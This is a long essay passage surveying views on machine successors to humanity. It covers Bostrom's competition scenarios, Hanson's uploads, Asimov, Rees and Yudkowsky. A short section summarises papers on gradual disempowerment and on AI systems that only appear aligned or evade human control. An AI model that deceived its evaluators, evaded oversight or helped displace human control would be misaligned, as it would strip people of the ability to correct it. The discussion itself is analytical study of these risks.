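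### How competition could remove what we value

Human evolution is slow, mainly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and other machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would not have to grow up. Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less. Machine minds might also foresee which traits would lose out and change themselves, so competition could alter them before it eliminated anybody.

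In Bostrom's scenario, such minds compete for energy, space and hardware. Some, whom he called hobbyists, spend part of their income on things they enjoy but that earn nothing. Others are pure maximisers, who put everything into earning more and making more copies. The maximisers grow faster, and over many generations they come to own most of the resources.

Natural selection produced humans who joke, dance and play games. Bostrom argued that such play presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but that nothing guarantees it will help their successors. Our desires already fit our circumstances badly in evolutionary terms. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Selection has not had time to produce people who want to, but it would have time among minds that copied themselves every few days.

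Bostrom also considered whether useless activities might survive as advertisements. A peacock's tail is hard to fake because only a healthy bird can grow and carry one, and art or humour might serve the same purpose among machines. He was sceptical, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads could also hire auditors to inspect one another's minds, much as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their wristwatches. Some displays are also not worth having, such as the ceremonies in which rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest publicly destroyed their wealth.

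He described two ways this competition might end. In the milder one, which he called All-Work-And-No-Fun, the survivors are conscious but do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Love, friendship, sport and philosophy have disappeared because they took time away from work.

In the other, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose business to those that don't. In the end there may be no whole minds left, only vast arrangements of modules. We generally assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, and these arrangements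 might feel nothing at all.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares this kind of loss to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that evolved in a laboratory. The RNA had everything it needed for copying, so it could lose most of its length, and the shorter strands outcompeted the originals.

Bostrom said the outsourcers' world, however rich and clever, would in a sense be uninhabited. The catastrophe was that it "would not contain even the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones whose welfare matters. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. He agreed with Leslie that wealth is worthless if nobody is there to enjoy it. In terms of the five endings, B has turned into D, even though the uploading worked and everyone who later rented a module had a good reason to.

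The argument that selection would remove play is stronger than the argument that it would remove consciousness. Leisure takes time and resources, but nobody knows whether consciousness does. If consciousness comes with the kind of thinking that makes a mind productive, competition will preserve it. Bostrom conceded that roughly human-sized minds might be the most efficient, for instance if a mathematics module worked well only with a language module tailored to it. He claimed only that we have no good reason to be confident that they would be.

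### Losing ground and dying out

Bostrom thought it important to distinguish two ways a group can lose to its competitors. It can lose absolutely, as its possessions shrink until it dies out, or only relatively, when its share of the total keeps falling but the group may still be growing.

As an illustration, suppose that equal populations of hobbyists and maximisers grow at 1.8% and 2% a year. After *t* years, the hobbyists' share of the total is

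1 ÷ (1 + (1.02/1.018)ᵗ).

Their share falls to 10% after about 1,120 years and to 1% after about 2,340, even though their number grows every year. By the time they make up 1% of the total, there are more than a billion billion times as many of them as at the start.

No real population could keep growing exponentially. Bostrom pointed out that even colonists spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) similarly notes that each individual takes up some space. Eventually the maximisers can expand only by taking what the hobbyists already have. If property rights are almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists keep their holdings and lose only in relative terms. Bostrom feared that they would otherwise die out, as the less efficient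 of two species in the same niche usually does.

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that the hobbyists' decline relative to the maximisers might or might not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. In 2004 he was firmer, calling it a disaster even if the hobbyists survived in undiminished numbers, because the maximisers would consume, "like a ravaging fire", resources that the hobbyists could have put to better use.

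The earlier position is easier to defend. A declining share is not a loss in itself, and Bostrom also acknowledged that unfeeling robots that own property might increase the total resources available to everyone else. If the hobbyists would have grown at only 1.5% a year without the maximisers to trade with, they are better off in the example than they would have been alone. The outcome is a disaster only compared with a future in which the hobbyists get most of what the maximisers took, and anyone who calls it one would have to show that such a future was possible.

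The case where the hobbyists disappear is less debatable, and it shows how replacement could be a catastrophe without any killing. If each generation leaves fewer descendants who care about anything but work, nobody has to die early. In the sum G + (H − S), the harm of going extinct, G, can then be close to zero while the value of the successors' future, S, falls towards zero. On a further-loss view, the outcome could be almost as bad as the asteroid.

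This also makes ending C harder to judge. The first machines might be conscious, kind and fond of music, and people might reasonably welcome them. But whether the replacement was a catastrophe would depend on how competition later changed the machines.

### Putting one power in charge of selection

Moravec had accepted that Darwinian selection would ultimately determine what machines valued. Bostrom rejected the idea that fitter beings deserve to inherit the world. If a plague killed all mammals, he wrote, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing.

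Bostrom first considered preventing maximisers from arising. Machines could check each copy against the original, so random errors need not accumulate as they do in genes. But minds also change by learning, enhancing themselves and combining modules in new ways, and only a completely static society could prevent all such changes. In any case, some people alive today would probably make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if they could. They would be among the first uploads, and he saw no ethical way to exclude them.

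As an alternative, Bostrom suggested that a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise "hobbyists", conscious minds with interests of their own, so that living well was no longer a handicap. He gave three reasons why a free market would not achieve this on its own. Powerful maximisers might rob the hobbyists or persuade legislatures to confiscate their wealth. The hobbyists' own values might drift over time. And even if a million people wanted hobbyists to exist in the distant future, each might leave the others to pay for it.

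A country that taxed its most productive members would fall behind countries that did not, so selection would continue between countries instead of between individuals. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, could control this selection. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a benevolent superintelligence, a dictatorship or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. It could leave most of life alone, as long as it could prevent any rival from emerging.

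The wrong people or the wrong machine might control a singleton, and the power that let it protect hobbyists for ever would also let it suppress them for ever. Bostrom admitted that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, which he had listed as a shriek in 2002. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable, because its rulers would see no better way of life abroad and could stagnate without falling behind.

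Besides world government, Assadi suggests two ways to avoid a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Independent powers might make binding agreements not to compete in certain ways, or defence might become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. If humanity doesn't die out first, the probability of such a future is then at least the probability that all three safeguards fail. For example, someone who thought world government had a 50% chance of failing, and that each of the others had a 50% chance of failing if those before it had failed, would have to accept a probability of at least 12.5%.

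Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Most people alive then would probably not have chosen this outcome. Still, an unchosen future need not be bad in the long run, since the farmers' descendants include everyone who now enjoys modern medicine. Assadi also notes that competition does not always prevail. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and easing the restrictions might make those countries more competitive.

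### Hanson's readiness to accept the outcome

Robin Hanson had set out much of the economic reasoning a decade earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994). He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who will let others copy her as long as each copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Lenders pay for the copies' hardware and are repaid from the copies' wages. Because the copies can start work at once, their number rises and wages fall to the lowest that she, or any other lawyer like her, will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person.

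The same process selects for certain values. The uploads who multiply are those who work hard for little, enjoy life even when it is difficult, and do not much mind that a particular copy may run out of money and lose its body. Hanson expected them to give up "frills" that did not contribute to long-term productivity. He did not expect them to become as poor as possible, because those who made copies recklessly would also lose out.

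Hanson's upload scenario resembles Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun, but Hanson recommended accepting the uploads, or at worst taxing them, instead of banning or segregating them. Total wealth would grow, so ordinary people who had invested early enough could stop working and still get richer. He advised those who did not want to be copied in large numbers to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". They would lose only relative to others, an outcome Bostrom later called a disaster.

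The bioethicist James Hughes described Hanson's scenario as a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two men argued about it by email in 2006. In the published exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson protested that he was forecasting this future, not recommending it. He argued that wages could stay well above the cost of making an upload only if population controls far harsher than China's prevented the vast majority of possible uploads from existing. Bostrom's singleton might have to impose such controls. Whether it should depends partly on whether a huge number of hard but worthwhile lives is better than a small number of comfortable ones, and people who accept all of Hanson's economics can still disagree about that.

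The two scenarios also cover different periods. Hanson assumed that uploads would remain whole minds, which act as though they have feelings and value being alive. He thought that once engineers could merge minds or split off parts of them, the upload era would end and prediction would become particularly hard. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario begins at that point. So Hanson's willingness to accept poor but contented uploads does not show that he would accept a world of unfeeling modules.

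Hanson (1998) applied similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists send out seeds, which land at resource-rich places such as stars, grow into colonies and launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce property rights in places nobody has reached, so whoever arrives first takes the resources. Colonists who stop to enjoy themselves fall behind. After enough generations, the leading edge consists only of colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, and on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. Bostrom cited this race in 2002 as a related way to end in a whimper.

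Hanson (2008) was calmer than Bostrom about the prospect. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes colonists who spend almost nothing on luxuries but "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives", as people at subsistence level have done through most of history. Hanson said he was neither praising nor criticising this future, and that his attitude would have to depend on the realistic alternatives. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

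The same chapter contains a more hopeful possibility, in which a colony far behind the leading edge keeps back a small part of its resources and settles down. This hardly slows the race ahead. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. The settlers could then fill the regions behind the frontier and live in ways that the race did not dictate. If so, patient hobbyists could compete as hard as anyone at first and enjoy what they had gained later. But they would have to keep wanting the same things through many generations of hard competition, and Hanson's own theory of uploads gives reasons to doubt that they would.

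In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith argued that even if people learn to give machines the values they intend, agents with good values may be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake. One commenter estimated that doing nothing about such competitors would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if defenders in space did not have a large enough advantage. A 20% loss would be enormous, though on most readings of Bostrom's definition it would not be an existential catastrophe.

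### Competition among AI systems

Bostrom's scenario requires minds that can copy themselves, and it may take a very long time to unfold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes similar pressures on people and institutions that merely use AI. It argues that companies, governments and cultural organisations will all have reasons to rely less on people, and that those that refuse will lose their place to those that don't. Humans could permanently lose influence without any AI seeking power, and might eventually die out, since they need a large share of the world's resources to flourish.

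*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this might happen in business. AI systems first handle emails and administration, and later, firms that keep human managers cannot match the pace of firms that have replaced them. Human oversight here resembles hobbies in Bostrom's argument, since it takes time and competitors gain by doing without it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that human values could lose influence even while people are still working. Teams of people and AI might produce work that differs systematically from what people would have produced alone, and still win because they are more efficient.

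*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that we should not expect AI systems to want to enslave or exterminate us. Animals evolved to be selfish because they had to compete for resources, but people select AI systems for being useful, which if anything makes them too eager to please. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of machines with an innate desire for conquest, but Bostrom's scenario requires only that his maximisers devote no resources to what we value. The argument also depends on people continuing to do the selecting.

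*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines what happens if people stop controlling which AI systems spread. People can establish alignment, roughly meaning AI behaviour that benefits them, by choosing which systems to fund, deploy and copy. But if they evaluate the systems imperfectly, the ones that spread may only appear aligned or may find ways to evade control. After human control ends, alignment gradually erodes unless people keep favouring the systems that help them, and natural selection may eliminate that habit too. AI systems that can grow without human help may lose their alignment altogether. In another outcome, AI systems continue to do some things for people, but not enough to prevent a human decline. If the systems still depend on people in that case, the human population does not fall to zero, so the species survives, but the future belongs mostly to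 its successors.

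## Asimov in 1979 and Rees in 2003 on machines as heirs

Isaac Asimov and Martin Rees wrote their catalogues for the general public, while Bostrom and Hanson wrote mainly for other researchers. Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was the first non-fiction book to classify the whole range of disasters that could end humanity. Rees's *Our Final Century* followed in 2003, a year after Bostrom published his definition of existential risk.

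### Asimov's five classes

In the introduction to his book, which appeared in Spanish as *Las Amenazas de Nuestro Mundo*, Asimov explains that "catastrophe" comes from a Greek word for turning something upside down. It originally meant the climax of a play, so the catastrophe of a comedy could be a wedding. Tragedies made a deeper impression on audiences, and the word came to mean a disastrous ending. Asimov says the ending his book is about is that of the human species.

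He grades catastrophes by how much they destroy, starting with the largest.

| Class | What it ends | What could continue | Some of Asimov's topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All life in the universe | No life anywhere | Rising entropy; a collapsing universe |
| Second | Life in the solar system | The rest of the universe | The death of the Sun |
| Third | Life on Earth | The rest of the solar system | Comets and asteroids; ice ages |
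| Fourth | Human life | Other species | Infectious disease; war |
| Fifth | Civilisation | Human life, in a primitive and miserable state | Exhausted resources; overpopulation; computers |

The contents list on Barnes & Noble's page for *A Choice of Catastrophes* puts computers at the end of the final chapter, "The Dangers of Victory", after population, education and technology. The chapter deals with catastrophes of the fifth class, which people survive, so it is the natural place for harm that computers might do to civilisation. Even within that class, computers did not stand out to the reviewer in Kirkus Reviews, who summarised it in 1979 as overpopulation, pollution, limited resources and war.

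Replacement fits the fourth class rather than the fifth, because humans do not survive it. A catastrophe of the fourth class destroys human life but need not harm other forms of life. Asimov wrote that evolution could then continue and that the Earth would still make progress with a different set of inhabitants, but he still called such an outcome a catastrophe. He presumably had plants and animals in mind, though the description fits the machines of ending C very well.

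By these definitions, endings C and D are equally bad, because the machines' feelings don't change how much the replacement destroys. Ending E could be worse. A machine that killed every living thing on Earth would do as much damage as a third-class catastrophe, and one that dismantled the solar system, like Bostrom's calculating machine, would do as much as a second-class one. Asimov's classes don't count anything a successor might create, so they leave out S in the sum G + (H − S).

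His remarks about the theatre are slightly more compatible with Moravec's view. He wrote that if we think of human history as a tragedy, the death of humanity would be a catastrophe in both senses, the climax of the play and a disaster. Moravec could have accepted that it would be the climax but denied that it would be a disaster, since he thought the story ended happily, with machines succeeding us as our children.

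### Asimov's view of being replaced

Three years before the book came out, Asimov had been much more welcoming of machine successors. In October 1976 he talked with two local writers and a student at the State University of New York College at Brockport, and Ingersoll (1987) published the transcript as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*. Asked about his robot stories, Asimov said of machines intelligent enough to replace us, "I think they should." He did not expect robots to destroy their creators, because he assumed that people clever enough to build them would also know how to build in safeguards.

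Asimov gave two reasons. In evolution, one species had often replaced another because it was in some way more efficient, and he did not think *Homo sapiens* had any "divine right to the top rung". He thought that if something was better than we are, we should let it take our place. He also thought people were doing such a miserable job of preserving the Earth that the sooner something replaced us, the better for all other forms of life. When one of the writers, Jack Wolf, suggested that we might not leave much that anything except robots could live in, he answered that in another thirty years the replacement would come too late.

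In his first reason, Asimov moves from "more efficient" to "better", and Bostrom's example of the victorious germs counts against this. His second reason is stronger because it concerns how the successor treats the rest of life, not whether it wins. But it does not show that we need a successor, since a virus that killed only humans would relieve the other species just as well. To argue for replacement, Asimov would have to add that machines would do more for animals than our absence alone would, perhaps by deflecting asteroids or repairing the damage we had done.

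Asimov's confidence in safeguards also limits the kind of replacement he could have had in mind. The robots in his fiction obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm. Machines with such safeguards could hardly starve people out, as the robots in Moravec's *Robot* do. They could take over only if humanity dwindled peacefully, as in endings C and D. Asimov would then have had no evident reason to prefer C to D, because he asked that the machines be intelligent and better than us, and did not mention whether they would feel anything. The safeguards should rule out ending E. If they failed, his first reason would still favor the machine, because it would be more efficient than we are, but his second would count against it once it started turning forests into paperclips.

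Later in the same conversation, Asimov showed that human extinction mattered to him. Wolf reminded him of a debate with another science fiction writer, Donald Wollheim, in about 1938 over whether the Earth should surrender to invaders from a superior civilisation. Asimov had wanted to fight. He said that in the year of the Munich agreement he could not help thinking of the Nazis, and that as a Jew he would have been better off dead than under their rule. Nuclear weapons had since changed his mind. Individuals could choose to die rather than live under Communism, but he doubted it was wise to kill the whole human race to avoid it. Everyone being dead "is final", he said, whereas people who gave in might win in some later generation.

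This is compatible with welcoming machines if nuclear war was so terrible because nobody better would take our place. But the reason he gave was that a later generation of humans might recover what an earlier one had lost, and replacement by machines would prevent that as surely as a war would. He does not seem to have noticed the tension. He did say that he might give different answers to the same question at different times in his life, so what he said in 1976 should not be treated as the position he took in the book. His fiction is an even less reliable guide to his views. When fans wrote indignantly about a story in which robots endanger people, he replied that he had thought of a dramatic plot and was not going to let his own beliefs get in the way.

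### What Rees was afraid of losing

Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, originally titled his book *Our Final Century?*, with a question mark. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, he recalls that his British publisher removed the question mark and that the American publishers changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Campbell's (2003) review of the book gives the full subtitle as "Will the human race survive the twenty-first century?"

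Rees's best-known forecast in the book was that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving the century, though the title and subtitle suggest a book about extinction. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), an essay for Times Higher Education, he likewise wrote that new technology might threaten "our civilisation". In a passage from *On the Future* (2018) that Hanson quotes in a review, *On the Future by Rees*, he recalled that he had not thought we would wipe ourselves out, but had thought we would be lucky to avoid "devastating breakdowns". In Asimov's terms, he mainly expected a catastrophe of the fifth class.

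Rees still thought extinction worth worrying about because of how much it might prevent. In *Our Final Century*, he wrote that what happens on Earth this century could make the difference between a near-eternity of ever more complex and subtle forms of life and one that contains only base matter. He did not assume those forms of life would be human. In the Times Higher Education essay, he observed that many people who know how long evolution has taken still see humanity as some kind of culmination. The Sun is less than halfway through its life, so there may be at least as much time for evolution ahead of us as behind us.

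Rees therefore most feared the loss of life's longer future, and the human species mattered partly because that future might depend on it. On this view, the timing of extinction is crucial, because all of that future would be lost if people died out before any successor could look after itself, whereas most of it might survive if they died out later.

Rees also described superintelligence, writing that machines that surpass people could design still cleverer machines, and that the process might run out of control until nobody could predict what came next. By the standard of complex and subtle life, ending C could continue what he hoped for. Ending E could come close to the world of base matter, since a solar system full of paperclips is neither subtle nor alive, though the machine that made them would be extremely complex. The verdict on ending D depends, as under Bostrom's definition, on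 whether something that feels nothing can count as life.

In *We Should Take the 'Posthuman' Era Seriously* (2008), an essay for the website Edge, Rees argued that humans could change drastically within a few centuries. He found public planning inconsistent about timescales, since investors usually expect returns within a decade or two, but governments want radioactive waste sites to be secure for ten thousand years. The fossil fuels we burn in the next fifty years could also keep sea levels rising for a millennium or more. Rees pointed out that the beings who live with these results may not be people like us, and called us "custodians of a 'posthuman' future".

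A custodian looks after something for somebody else. If humans are custodians of the future, we would fail by destroying it before handing it over, but not necessarily by disappearing afterwards. Unlike Moravec, Rees did not base his argument on the successors being our children.

Rees often adds that this century is special. He told the Carnegie Council, in an interview about *On the Future* (2018), that it is the first in which one species can determine the planet's future. Hanson disagrees in his review, saying that people have always been able to do so and noting that they have long been changing the climate, the biosphere and the supply of natural resources. He is right that our century differs only in degree in those respects, but Rees's concern for the longer future does not require it to be unique. Human extinction in the Stone Age would also have prevented the machines and posthumans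 he imagines from ever existing.

### Whether electronic successors would feel anything

In his later work, Rees became more definite about who the successors would be. He wrote in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015) that people who disagree about AI disagree mostly about how fast it is advancing, and much less about where it is heading. The blog post *It Won't Be The Minds Of Humans, But Those Of Machines* quotes his Telegraph essay, in which his main reason was that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains. He thought humans may already be near the limit, whereas silicon computers have no such constraint. He concluded that machines would eventually understand the cosmos more fully than any human could.

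*On the Future* describes one way this might begin. The first settlers on Mars would be badly adapted to life there and out of reach of regulators on Earth, so they would have a motive and an opportunity to redesign themselves. Their descendants might become a new species and later replace their biological bodies with electronic ones. Electronic beings would not need an atmosphere and might prefer deep space to any planet. They need not take anything from the people who stay on Earth, and the human species could survive alongside them for a long time, which makes this a gentler prospect than any of the five endings.

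Rees did not claim to know whether such beings would be conscious. Consciousness might be peculiar to the organic brains of humans and other animals, or it might emerge in any sufficiently complex network. He thought the answer mattered because it would change how we ought to feel about the far future. In *On the Future*, he wrote that if the machines were zombies, we would not value their experiences as we value our own, and the posthuman future would seem bleak. He also asked why we should not welcome their eventual dominance if they were conscious.

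Rees had come to require consciousness, as Leslie did, and was apparently ready to accept machines that had it, which Leslie never said he was. He found ending D bleak and ending C welcome, although the two worlds might contain exactly the same discoveries. So he cannot have thought that understanding the cosmos was enough to make a future good, however much he looked forward to that understanding.

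Rees's question about why we should not welcome conscious machines has some obvious answers, such as that they might be miserable or cruel to one another. The machine in ending E might be conscious and enjoy making paperclips, but few people would find that comforting. Rees's earlier hope for complex and subtle forms of life would exclude such a machine, so his two standards work better together than either does alone. Someone who shares Finneron-Burns's feeling of kinship with humans could also answer that even a flourishing machine is not one of us.

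By Rees's standard, the origin of the successors also matters less. The summary of one of his Scientific American articles suggests that human intelligence may be a brief phase before machines take over, and that most aliens may be artificial for the same reason. If conscious machines already fill other parts of the galaxy, the universe would lose much less from humanity's extinction than he feared in 2003. Extinction would make the difference between living minds and base matter only if life is very rare, or if nothing from elsewhere ever came here.

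Asimov in 1976 and Rees in 2018 both thought that a successor could be good enough to make up for the end of the human species, but they valued different qualities in it. If unfeeling machines replaced us peacefully, restored the forests and protected the animals for millions of years, Asimov could have welcomed them without hesitation, since they would be better than we are at caring for the Earth, a task he thought we were failing. Rees would have found their lack of feeling bleak, but the animals would presumably feel something, so even by his standard the Earth would not be empty of experience.

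## Yudkowsky's change from trusting superintelligence to specifying its values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, has held two nearly opposite views of machine successors. In the 1990s he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what was right and do it, and he was willing to accept the end of humanity if that was right. By 2009 he thought a machine would create almost nothing of worth unless its goals came in detail from human values. He did not require successors to be human in either period.

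### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. The Singularity was the writer Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which minds smarter than ours appear and we can no longer predict what will happen. Yudkowsky argued that it would arrive suddenly. If computing speed doubles every two years, then machines that match human researchers will take two years to double their own speed. They will then think twice as fast, so the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole infinite series takes only

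2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Physical limits would presumably interrupt the series, but perhaps not before the machines were far beyond us. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to a mailing list in a message, *Sites*. He called the essay's advice, to get to the Singularity as fast as possible, an "Interim Meaning Of Life".

Yudkowsky was at first confident that superintelligence would turn out well. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls somebody asking how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought the question was mere denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so a superintelligence would have to be supremely moral.

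By 1997 he also had an argument that building one was the right thing to do, which he set out and rejected in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, and the expected advantage of building a superintelligence is

p × (value of building − value of not building) + (1 − p) × 0.

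Yudkowsky argued that if life has no meaning, our choices make no difference to the expected value, so we can act as though life has a meaning even if we doubt it. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, and he thought a superintelligence would have a better chance. He rejected the objection that it might wipe out humanity, because either doing so would be right, leaving nothing to object to, or nothing was right, so building the machine could not be wrong.

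This leaves out a possibility that Fabulich (1999) pointed out to him at the time in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, which is that a goal can have value only to the person who holds it. Human extinction could then matter enormously to humans, even if no argument would persuade an indifferent machine to prevent it. That possibility does not cancel out of the sum, so even someone who thinks it only 10% likely has to count the deaths of everyone alive as a loss.

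Yudkowsky later identified a related mistake in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), where he wrote that he had equated what is right with an argument that would compel any mind. The same assumption underlies his prediction in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) that a superintelligence would go quiet if it became certain that all goals had zero value. The machine in ending E would keep making paperclips even then, because that is its goal and it does not need to believe that paperclips are worth making.

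### Accepting the end of humanity

At first Yudkowsky assumed that ethical machines would let him live and upgrade him. He dropped this assumption in a September 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He was still sure that the machines would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it. He pointed out that humanity is certain to die within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater".

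Moravec had also argued that humanity was bound to end sooner or later, but he offered the consolation that our culture would survive in the machines. Yudkowsky's position in 1998 was more austere. He thought neither our culture nor our values had to survive, as long as our successors were right. He could have accepted the violence of ending E, but not its paperclips, which he would not have expected an intelligent machine to want.

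In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted to serve "the ultimate good", whatever it was, and hoped that it would include endless growth for every human being. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that our role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors", which covers both the uploads of ending B and the purpose-built machines of ending C. In December 1999 he gave a more practical reason for haste: AI would end human history "before it gets ugly", for example before a war fought with nanotechnology.

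Bostrom disagreed with Yudkowsky on the mailing list in December 1998. He wrote that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that he did not see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence might be able to tell good from bad and still not care, so its designers should build in strong moral drives, preferably ones that placed great value on human survival.

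Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was exactly the wrong answer. He asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, the machine might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom, and they would scream until they lost their minds. He argued that programmers should make the machine look for correct answers instead of giving it particular ones. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure the machine was kind to humans.

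Yudkowsky was right that a small mistake in a machine's goals could be disastrous, and this later became his main argument. But that danger is a reason to leave human values out only if the machine will find the right values without being given human ones. Bostrom had given a reason to doubt that it would, and Yudkowsky's reply did not address that reason.

### Friendly AI

In November 2000 Yudkowsky told the mailing list that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about the problem because he assumed morality was objective, but had since got over this. He had begun working full-time on how to put a morality into a machine. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he had previously put his effort into justifying not doing so.

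*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) was the first long work to result from this change. Bostrom recommended an earlier version in his 2002 paper. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, however intelligent the systems become. This definition excludes safeguards that work only while the machine is weak or misinformed.

Yudkowsky imagined a planet where politicians from two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether to drive on the right or the left, though both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. Programmers from either party might be tempted to build its rule into a traffic-control system. They would do better to give the system the goal of reducing accidents and let it work out which side is safer.

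In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the friendly thing even if one programmer had misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one to do so even if all of them had. If somebody later wrote a better book with an utterly different philosophy, the machine would redesign itself accordingly. He still hoped, as he had in 1998, that a machine would improve on its makers' morality, but he now thought they had to supply whatever it would use to recognise an improvement.

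He illustrated this with a machine similar to Bostrom's calculating machine. It destroys humanity to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Sceptics used such stories to show that any definition of friendliness would have loopholes. Yudkowsky replied that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, already knows that the machine is behaving badly. We make that judgement with something complicated in our heads, and a machine that fully understood how we make it might not need a definition without loopholes.

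### Why intelligence does not fix goals

In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, Yudkowsky jokingly argues that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion does not follow, because the superintelligence would also have to want to build them. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will cure diseases or be kind because it will be clever enough is making the same mistake.

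In the chapter he also explained which of its makers' errors a machine could correct. If Charles Babbage had built an intelligent machine before anyone knew that the Earth goes round the Sun, and had given it sound methods of reasoning, it could have discovered this for itself. Similarly, programmers who want people to be happy, and wrongly believe that communism would achieve this, should give the machine the goal of making people happy rather than introducing communism. It can then learn that they were wrong about communism.

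A machine can learn that the Earth moves by observing the sky, but no observation will show it that a final goal such as making paperclips is mistaken. It may learn that humans think paperclips are pointless, which will help it predict what they do, but it would change its goal for this reason only if it already cared what humans think.

The claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal is now called the orthogonality thesis. Caplan (2016), the economist whose argument about totalitarianism Assadi quotes, reproduces a version in which Yudkowsky also rejects moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without having some motivation to do it. Because of the jargon, Caplan was not sure whether he accepted the whole statement, but he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

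The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it does not show that the machines people actually build will have terrible goals. Yudkowsky needed a further argument that it is hard to give a machine good goals.

### What happens when one value is missing

He made that argument in *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky 2009). He wrote that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals, such as consistency. He gave three examples of minds that have all but one part of what humans value.

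The first mind lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. The second values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it forever feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third values everything except experience itself. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. This is ending D, and Yudkowsky thought such a universe might as well not exist, though he admitted that consciousness still confused him and that he wasn't quite sure such a mind was possible.

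The example of boredom is the most surprising, because curiosity seems so useful that any intelligent machine ought to have it. Yudkowsky's answer was that a machine needs to explore only until exploring stops paying. Suppose that a machine will have a million experiences. Each new kind of experience has a value somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the machine decides in advance to try n kinds and then repeat the best one. The best of n kinds has an expected value of n/(n + 1), so the expected total is

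n/2 + (1,000,000 − n) × n/(n + 1).

This is greatest when n is about 1,413. The machine spends 0.14% of its existence trying new things and the rest repeating one of them. If the total left out the value of variety, a person in the machine's position would get bored and accept a lower total.

Critics have objected that real aims are more demanding than this. A machine cannot develop fusion power or dismantle planets by repeating a single action, so it would have to keep exploring for a long time, and its civilisation might be interesting. If several machines competed, they might keep one another inventive for longer still. These are good reasons to expect an interesting beginning, but the interest might not last once the machine had learnt what it needed, and everything it invented along the way would still be used to make paperclips.

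### Dialling nine digits out of ten

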